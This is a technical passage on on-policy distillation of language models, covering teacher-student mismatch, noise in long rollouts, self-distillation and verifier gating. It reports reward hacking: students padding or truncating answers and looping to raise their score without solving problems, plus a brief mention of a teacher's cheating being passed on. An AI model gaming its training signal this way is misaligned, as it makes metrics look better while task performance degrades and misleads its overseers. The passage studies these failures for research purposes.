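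Coverage measures how exposed a student is to this. Zhang, Liao and colleagues calculate it by taking the smallest set of the teacher's most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%, then adding up the probabilities the student gives those tokens. At the point in the ribbon problem where the teacher gives "−" a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that token, so the student's coverage is the probability it gives "−", which is 0.50.

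They then used JustRL-1.5B to teach two students. R1-Distill-1.5B, which JustRL-1.5B was built from, had high coverage, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from a different model family, had much lower coverage. They measured the forward KL from teacher to student before and after training, on a fixed set of teacher-written prefixes. R1-Distill-1.5B moved closer to the teacher across different kinds of position. Qwen3-1.7B-Base moved further away at positions where it already disagreed strongly with the teacher and was confident in its own choice. Where it did improve at low-coverage positions, the gain was small compared with its gap from the teacher.

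These students differ in more than coverage, so the researchers also compared two teachers for the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B. Its coverage was higher with JustRL than with R1-Distill-7B. With JustRL, its coverage kept rising and its AMC 2023 accuracy improved substantially, but with the 7B teacher it gained little. Li, Zuo and colleagues found the same contrast, which shows that a teacher and student from the same family are not necessarily a good pair.

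### Interference between tokens

In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so an update at one token also moves the others. Write hᵢ for the gradient of the log-probability of the token at position i. After one small step, that log-probability changes by about

ηℓᵢ‖hᵢ‖² + η Σ ℓⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ), summed over all other positions j

The first term always follows the teacher's signal for the token. The second can reinforce it, cancel it or reverse it.

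Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that the second term often outweighs the first. When an update included only one position, the token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its log-ratio. In ordinary training it did so only about half the time, no matter how large the log-ratio was. In one batch, one end-of-response token with a log-ratio of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence among the 200 positions examined.

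Agreement was near 50% across the tested pairs, so interference alone cannot explain why some pairs succeed and others fail. It does explain how a few badly mismatched tokens can disturb learning elsewhere in a rollout. Capping the log-ratios limits the influence of those tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a cap raised the average score of the student trained by the 4B-GRPO teacher from 26.7% to 28.1%. Compressing large values instead of cutting them off raised it only to 26.8%, but worked better than the cap with the 1.7B-GRPO teacher.

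### Closing the gap before or during training

Off-policy training can raise the probability of tokens the student almost never writes, because it uses text the student did not write. A short stage of imitation before OPD therefore addresses the coverage problem. Li, Zuo and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 200,000 solutions, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate them, and then ran OPD with the same teacher. This student stayed ahead of one that went straight to OPD, but it also received far more training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of closer agreement. The teacher's solutions can also pass on its cheating, as they did in Countdown-Code.

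Zhang, Liao and colleagues also changed the OPD update, using a method they call state-dependent KL routing. They kept the ordinary log-ratio at most positions, but switched to forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens when coverage fell below 0.2, or when more than 30% of the teacher's probability on its likely tokens was on tokens to which it gave over six times the student's probability. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's, so the neglected token in the two-token example above would gain 0.0018η per visit, about 100 times as much as under OPD.

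The table gives average percent accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 to 2026. Qwen3-8B was always the teacher, but the supervised models learned from its long-reasoning mode and had a higher length limit, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Student | Base model, OPD | Base model, routing | Supervised model | Supervised, then OPD | Supervised, then routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
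| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.4 | 30.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 59.7 |

Routing added 1.4 to 2.5 points on mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points on programming. Most of the programming gain came from LiveCodeBench. Routing made each training step 2.5% to 6.8% slower. Applying forward KL at every position did not work better, so the gain does not come simply from using more forward KL.

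The gain also depends on the settings. When the researchers varied one threshold at a time for the 1.7B base model, six of the alternatives averaged between 15.6% and 16.9%, little or no better than the 15.8% of ordinary OPD. The setting that reached 18.1% was the best of those tried, on the same benchmarks. The improvement at all three model sizes is more persuasive than any single number. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports consistent gains from a related method that directly raises the probability of the teacher's missing tokens and limits the penalty for tokens the student overuses.

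### Feedback late in a long rollout

As a rollout gets longer, the student's text tends to drift further from anything the teacher would write. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this drift in a simple navigation task. They trained a teacher to move across a plane to one target and a student to move to another, then used on-policy distillation to redirect the student. The angle between the two targets set the degree of mismatch. The teacher's feedback was reliable near its own path and became noisier further away.

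They compared updates that use only the current step's log-ratio with updates that also add the log-ratios of all later steps. Both worked when the targets were 30 or 45 degrees apart. At 60 degrees and above, the current-step updates still worked, but adding later steps made the updates unreliable because noise from the end of the path fed back into the first moves.

A short calculation shows how fast such noise can build up. If the noise at step k is independent of the rest and has a standard deviation of δk, the variance it adds to the update for the first of T steps is

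δ²(1² + 2² + … + T²) = δ²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies this by almost 880. The linear growth in noise is an assumption, but *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without it. The paper shows that the worst-case variance grows with T⁴ when the update includes later tokens and with T² when it does not. The lower variance is the practical reason for the common shortcut of using only a token's own log-ratio, even though this is biased.

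Language models show the same kind of decay. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which a 32-billion-parameter teacher became less accurate and less confident as the prefix from a 1.5-billion-parameter student grew. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone was not the cause.

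A teacher may recognise a bad step in a rollout even when it cannot continue that rollout to a correct solution. Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested the training signal more directly by running on-policy distillation on one tenth of each rollout at a time. Training on early and middle segments helped the student most. The benefit shrank towards the end, and training on late segments could leave the student worse than before.

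A developer can therefore save computation by stopping rollouts early. This doesn't work with RLVR, which needs a final answer to check. With R1-Distill-1.5B as student and JustRL as teacher, ordinary OPD averaged 54.8% on three competitions after 29.7 hours of training. Training on only the first quarter of the maximum rollout length reached 55.0% in 10.2 hours, and training on the first tenth reached 53.3% in 5.3 hours. Starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them reached 55.1% in 10.1 hours.

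Stopping early works only if the early text contains what the teacher has to teach. In a harder navigation task with an obstacle on the way, training on the first 25% of each path led to a 93% success rate, but training on the first 20% led to a 0% success rate. Gradually lengthening the portion used for training succeeded every time. JustRL's advantage over R1-Distill seems to be a general way of reasoning that appears from the start, but a skill needed only late in a long task would probably not transfer from short rollouts.

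Liu, Lou and colleagues try to keep long rollouts useful. Where the student is uncertain, their method adds a reward for choosing tokens that make the teacher more confident about the next one. With a limit of 39,000 tokens, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2026 from 30.0% to 34.9%. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the student scored lower than with ordinary OPD, which would make sense if the teacher's feedback is still reliable at that length and the extra reward only interferes with it.

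### Different habits and different tokens

Li, Zuo and colleagues argue that, besides skill, a teacher needs a way of thinking compatible with the student's and knowledge that the student's training did not already provide. They measure compatibility by the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens at the same position.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they compared the post-trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher trained by applying GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base. The two teachers had broadly similar scores, but the GRPO teacher began with a higher overlap and produced a better student. A different starting point probably explains why a 4B model trained with GRPO did badly with the same student in the four-teacher experiment. Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to a model that had already been post-trained, which had probably moved it further from a student that had not.

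A reverse experiment by Li, Zuo and colleagues is the clearest case of a stronger teacher making a student worse. They first trained JustRL-1.5B with R1-Distill-1.5B, its own version from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they replaced the teacher with R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to the same level along nearly the same path.

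This makes sense because OPD pulls the student towards the teacher's token probabilities, and the 7B and 1.5B models must have had very similar probabilities on the student's text. The larger model's higher score came from abilities that barely affected its probabilities there. Further reinforcement learning can give a teacher something new to teach. For example, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which was trained from R1-Distill-7B with reinforcement learning, was a much better teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B than R1-Distill-7B was.

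"Thinking pattern" is a loose term, and overlap is an imperfect measure of it. When Li, Zuo and colleagues ran OPD on problems from the teacher's own training, the student improved more than it did with other problems, but its overlap with the teacher was lower. In successful runs, overlap typically rose from about 72% to above 91%. Overlap may be more useful for checking that a student is learning than for choosing a teacher beforehand.

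Some apparent disagreements between student and teacher arise only because the two models split the same text into different tokens. Fu and colleagues give the example of the tag that opens a model's reasoning. The student may write the opening bracket as a separate token, whereas the teacher would use one token for the bracket and the first two letters. The teacher then gives the bare bracket a low probability, so the update penalises the student even though both models would write the same tag.

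Ignoring problematic special tokens raised a Qwen2.5-7B student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. More than three-quarters of that gain came from five more problems solved on AIME 2024, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The teacher, OpenThinker3-7B, was a fine-tuned version of the student, which suggests that formatting conventions can conflict even between closely related models. The mismatch can do much more damage when it involves the special token that ends a response.

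Comparing the models over several of the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the one the student wrote, raised the average to 41.7% without ignoring any tokens. For models with different tokenisers, *SimpleOPD* (2026) compares probabilities only where both tokenisers split the text the same way.

### Does OPD raise the student's ceiling?

Wang and colleagues conclude that OPD, like RLVR, helps a model find solutions it could already produce and does not give it fundamentally new ones. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after OPD with teachers of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions were clearly ahead with up to about 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed with more attempts, and the untrained model eventually matched them.

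The coverage calculation supports the same conclusion. In OPD, the student trains only on tokens it writes, so training will rarely reinforce a solution that depends on tokens the student almost never writes. Imitation does not have this limit in principle, because the teacher's text contains those tokens even if the student would not have written them.

But pass@1024 is a crude measure of ability when the grading counts only final answers, so the untrained student may have caught up partly by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME when the reasoning also had to be correct, but nobody has reported that test for OPD.

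OPD can also appear to reduce the number of problems a student is able to solve at all. In the experiments by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, the supervised 4-billion-parameter model solved 71.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. This fell to 67.2% after ordinary OPD and 69.5% after OPD with routing, although both methods raised accuracy on single attempts. They suggest that OPD concentrates the student on fewer ways of solving a problem.

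Part of that drop may come from a difference in scoring. The scores after OPD are estimates made by resampling the eight attempts with replacement, which counts a problem solved in one of eight attempts as only 66% solved. The supervised models' scores all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, as they would if such a problem counted as fully solved. The 8-billion-parameter student still improved on this measure after OPD, from 72.9% to 75.9%, despite the apparently stricter scoring.

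## How students satisfy a teacher without solving the task

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains a student to raise its average log-ratio. The student can do this by solving problems more as the teacher would. Even with a capable teacher, it can also raise this average by changing the length of its answers or by drifting into text where almost any model would predict the same next word.

A single rollout can score above zero, but the average over many rollouts can rise only as far as zero, which it reaches when the student and teacher agree. This average doesn't measure whether the text they agree on is good.

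### Padding an answer or cutting it short

Wang and colleagues describe two ways a student can raise its average log-ratio through length alone, one of which is to add filler. Suppose a wrong solution has 300 tokens and a total log-ratio of −60, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 2,700 tokens of filler to which both models assign the same probability, the total stays at −60 but the average penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size, −0.02, even though the mistake is still there.

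A student can also raise its average log-ratio by stopping early. Suppose the first 20 tokens of that solution only restate the problem and have a total log-ratio of +1, while the other 280 total −61. The full solution averages −0.2 per token, while stopping after the restatement averages +0.05, not counting the token that ends the response. A teacher would normally assign that token a low probability so early, but stopping still scores higher if the token's log-ratio is above −5.2, which means the teacher's probability of ending there is more than about 1/180 of the student's.

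When Qwen3-1.7B learned from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, its responses grew until they hit the length limit. These responses were cut off before a final answer and scored badly, yet the average advantage kept rising. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from the 1.7B-GRPO teacher, it ended up writing only very short, safe openings, again with a high advantage. The same pair had produced the best student in the four-teacher comparison, where the researchers capped the log-ratios.

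The averaging explains why the training curve misleads, but it probably doesn't fully explain the padding. If each token's update uses only its own log-ratio, a neutral filler token gets an update of zero, regardless of its effect on the average. Averaging within each rollout does weaken the penalty on the original mistake, much like GRPO's length bias. But for the student to learn to pad, something must also make it less likely to stop, and the obvious candidate is the log-ratio of the ending token.

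Besides capping extreme log-ratios, Wang and colleagues tried log-scale compression, which replaces a log-ratio ℓ with

sign(ℓ) · log(1 + |ℓ|)

Compression barely changes small values but turns −3.00 into −1.39 and −12.9 into −2.63. With the 4B-GRPO teacher, the cap also shortened responses. With the 1.7B-GRPO teacher, the cap raised the average over seven benchmarks from 28.1% to 28.6%, and compression raised it to 30.4%.

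The researchers report that these changes eliminate length exploitation, but neither changes the averaging. If the −60 came from ten tokens at −6 each, compression would shrink the total to about −19.5, but padding would still cut the average tenfold. The changes more likely work by limiting the influence of the few tokens that dominate an update.

### Agreeing on a loop

After a student has repeated a sentence several times in a row, the most likely continuation is the same sentence again, so even a teacher that would never have started the loop gives it high probability. *Mismatch Matters* calls this degenerate agreement. In one rollout, the student kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant." The student's and teacher's top predictions matched at every token, and the median KL divergence fell to 0.0004. Another student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

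On a fixed set of prompts, the share of rollouts with such loops rose from 16.8% before OPD to 48.4% after. The researchers took the repeating text from real rollouts and varied the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between the models by a factor of 63 and made the teacher's next-token predictions more confident. When the teacher continued a looping prefix by always choosing the most likely token, it kept the loop going 93% of the time.

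Agreement between student and teacher is a poor guide to which positions the student should train on. With Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training only on the 20% of positions where the models disagreed most raised average accuracy from 6.9% to 14.6%, compared with 7.2% when training only on the 60% where they agreed most.

The proposed correction, TIDE, ignores well-matched positions and treats two kinds of disagreement separately. Where the student overuses a token, TIDE replaces the log-ratio with

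2(e^(ℓ/2) − 1)

which stays close to ℓ for small disagreements but never falls below −2. A log-ratio of −3.00 becomes −1.55, and one of −12.9 becomes almost exactly −2. Where the student neglects tokens the teacher prefers, TIDE raises the probability of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens directly, without waiting for the student to sample them. Each correction applies to the worst 20% of positions.

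The table shows how the parts contributed for the same two models, averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OPD | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Only the most mismatched positions | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| The same, with bounded penalties | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Only the teacher's neglected tokens | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| Bounded penalties and neglected tokens (TIDE) | 20.3% | 7,300 |

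The share of responses without a boxed answer fell from 65.5% under ordinary OPD to 5.4% under TIDE. For a better-matched teacher-student pair, TIDE raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%.

In these runs, accuracy could improve without a reduction in looping. Training on mismatched positions alone doubled accuracy while making responses even longer. A version of TIDE with a quarter of the usual weight on neglected tokens scored 20.1%, almost the same as the full version, and its responses averaged 26,900 tokens. The repeated phrase "I hope it is correct" suggests that many of these students may have answered before they started looping.

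### The token that ends a response

Zhang, Liao and colleagues traced a collapse of this kind to a single token. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ends its responses with an end-of-text token, while the teacher, Qwen3-8B, uses an end-of-message token. The teacher gives the student's end token almost no probability, so each time the student uses it, the update makes the student less likely to stop. The student rarely samples the teacher's end token, so it doesn't learn to use that one either. It keeps writing past its answer and starts to repeat itself, at which point the teacher also predicts repetition.

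They tested this explanation in two runs. In one, they treated the two endings as the same token when computing the log-ratio. In the other, they kept the mismatch but removed the update wherever the student sampled an ending.

| | Original | Endings aligned | Ending updates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts that hit the length limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Average response length in validation | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
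| Teacher's probability on tokens in both models' top 16 | 0.988 | 0.989 | about 0.99 |

Removing the update worked as well as aligning the tokens, so the damage came from penalizing the student's own ending, not from its failure to learn the teacher's. Monitoring the overlap between the two models during OPD would not have revealed this failure, because the overlap was practically the same in the failed run and the repaired ones (last row).

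Responses still grew longer when the researchers computed the reverse KL over 16 tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one. In mathematics training, the average response went from 1,200 to 4,100 tokens, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 100%.

A constant, heavy penalty on a token does not always cause a collapse. Zhang, Liao and colleagues started from the aligned run and set the teacher's log-probability to −10 whenever the student wrote a chosen ordinary token. They tested five tokens separately, including "The", "So" and the marker for a heading. Each time, the student stopped using the token and accuracy fell only slightly. The student can begin a sentence with many words besides "The", most of which the teacher accepts, but it has only one way to end a response.

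They conclude that a mismatch is harmful when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a token that the response needs and the student cannot produce. The injected penalties test only part of this conclusion. A large negative signal was not enough to cause collapse, but none of the penalties made an ordinary token both necessary to the response and impossible for the student to produce.

This one token may cause much of what more elaborate methods repair. The aligned run averaged 18.5% on AMC 2023 and three years of AIME. In the main experiments with the same student and teacher, ordinary OPD averaged 15.8% and KL routing 18.1%. If the runs are comparable, matching the endings helped as much as routing did. *Mismatch Matters* used the same two models for its badly matched pair, so its loops may have had the same cause.

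### Teachers that already have the answer

A model can also be its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt includes privileged information, which is text the student does not see, such as a worked solution. This makes the teacher very accurate without making the model larger. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that were hard for it. It answered 30% correctly unaided and 98% with the full solutions in its prompt.

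Seeing the solutions also shortened the model's average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873 and reduced words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", from 182.5 per response to 8.8. A model that can see the solution has nothing to reconsider, but for a student without it, writing "wait" may be the first step towards noticing a mistake.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) examines the log-ratios of such words. In a rollout that reached the right answer, a teacher with privileged information gave one "but" a log-ratio of −12.70. Teachers without that information tended to support these words. The table shows how a Qwen3-1.7B student's average accuracy on three competitions changed.

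| Teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| The student's own starting model with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when it was not given the solution. Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models by self-distillation, and all five got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

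The damage depended on how long the student could write. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models matched or beat their old scores, but with 32,000 or more they matched or fell below them. The 4,096-token limit on training rollouts does not seem to explain this, because ordinary OPD improved the student under the same limit. Qwen3-4B also kept its accuracy when its training rollouts came from the mode that answers without long reasoning.

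It is less certain whether the loss of words expressing doubt caused the drop in accuracy. Across the five models, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per thousand tokens, and Kaur and colleagues leave the cause open. Kim and colleagues tested the link by penalising ten such words during ordinary GRPO. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Suppressing doubt can therefore reduce accuracy, but it may not explain the whole drop.

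A model trained to imitate correct examples can still learn the wrong habit. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the responses without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in its prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower scores for all five models trained on correct reasoning that contained no expressions of doubt, including a fall from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

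Self-distillation has worked well on narrower tasks. In chemistry, it improved scores faster than GRPO while shortening responses, and Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came in only six types. They varied the number of mathematics problems used in training. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. It did worst on new problems after training on the smallest sets, so the quick gains reflected familiarity with the training problems.

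Kaur and colleagues also report that self-distillation helps instruction-tuned models more reliably than reasoning models, but the evidence is thin. After training on Countdown number puzzles, the two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points, while one reasoning model lost 1.1 and the other gained 1.6.

A student that doesn't see the solution also cannot learn everything a teacher does with it. Suppose two word problems begin alike, but one needs subtraction and the other addition. Each teacher has seen the solution to its problem, so it predicts the right operation with certainty from the start. The student can only learn a mixture of the two predictions until the text shows which operation is needed. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which students learned an average of their teachers, and that average lacked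 information the students needed.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes the harm to the kind of extra information the teacher receives, not to the method itself. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that showing the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem produced better students, on average, than showing it the correct answer to the actual problem, so some of the benefit must come from something other than access to the correct answer.

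A more direct test of a privileged teacher is whether it ranks the student's correct rollouts above the wrong ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, keeping the rollouts fixed and changing only the teacher's prompt. The teacher ranked the rollouts best when its prompt contained two successful attempts and one failed attempt by the same student. Training with such prompts beat both GRPO and an earlier form of self-distillation on LiveCodeBench. However, a verifier sorts the attempts into successes and failures, so a false positive puts a wrong solution in the teacher's prompt as an example to follow.

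### Letting a verifier decide when to use the teacher

Several methods use a verifier's verdict to decide when the teacher's feedback should count. In Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues' *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a rollout that scores above its group's average contributes only if the teacher gives it more probability than the student does, and any other rollout contributes only if the teacher gives it less. This prevents the feedback from discouraging correct solutions that the teacher would not have written, or from reinforcing wrong ones.

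With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the gate raised the average over six benchmarks to 46.9%, from 44.0% under ordinary OPD. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, still fell from 52.1% before training to 48.6%, though it fell further under ordinary OPD, to 46.3%.

The rule also fails when every rollout in a group is correct. None then scores above the average, so the gate treats them all as failures. It then trains only on those to which the teacher assigns lower probability, which are the correct but unfamiliar solutions it was meant to protect.

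The ribbon problem shows how the gate reintroduces verifier errors. The lax checker accepts the rollout that added the lengths, which ordinary OPD would have penalised at the "+". If the teacher gives the whole rollout less probability than the student does, the gate discards it and the teacher's correction is lost, though GRPO would have reinforced the mistake. If the checker instead gives a false negative on an unusual correct solution, the gate treats the solution as a failure and pulls the student away from it, as ordinary OPD would have done.

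Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, replace the yes-or-no gate with a correlation. For each rollout in a group, they compute how much more probable the teacher finds it than a fixed reference model does, on a log scale. The correlation c between these values and the verdicts then sets the student's target,

target ∝ T^(1 + λc) · R^(−λc)

where T and R are the teacher's and the reference model's probabilities for a token, and λ sets the strength of the effect. When c is zero, this is ordinary OPD. A positive c moves the target beyond the teacher, and a negative one moves it back towards the reference model or past it.

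Suppose the values for the four ribbon rollouts are +2 for subtracting, −2 for adding, and 0 for the other two. With exact matching, c is +0.82. The lax checker accepts both the subtraction and the addition, so c is 0 and the verdicts contribute nothing. A wrong answer key that accepted only 3 1/2 would make c −0.82. With λ = 1, the target would then be T^0.18 · R^0.82, and the student would learn mostly from the reference model even though the teacher was right. Shi and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary OPD on eight mathematics benchmarks, but the method depends on accurate verdicts.

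Other designs use the verifier differently. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the verdict to select failed rollouts for extra guidance from the teacher, so a false positive leaves a mistake without that guidance. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the verifier check the teacher's own answers to each prompt, and where the teacher is unreliable, the student can learn from verdicts alone. This removes teachers that cannot solve the problem, but not those that solve it and still score the student's text badly. A verifier that rejects the teacher's answer format would also exclude a good teacher. In RLSD, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the verdict sets the direction of every update and the teacher affects only its size, so a false positive reinforces the wrong answer much as it does in RLVR.

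Gating also does little to prevent loops. A verifier will reject a looping rollout that never reaches an answer, but the teacher and student agree on almost every token of the loop, so distilling it changes the student very little. Discouraging the loop requires a penalty based on the verifier's verdict, as in GRPO, which can supply one only if another rollout in the group succeeds.
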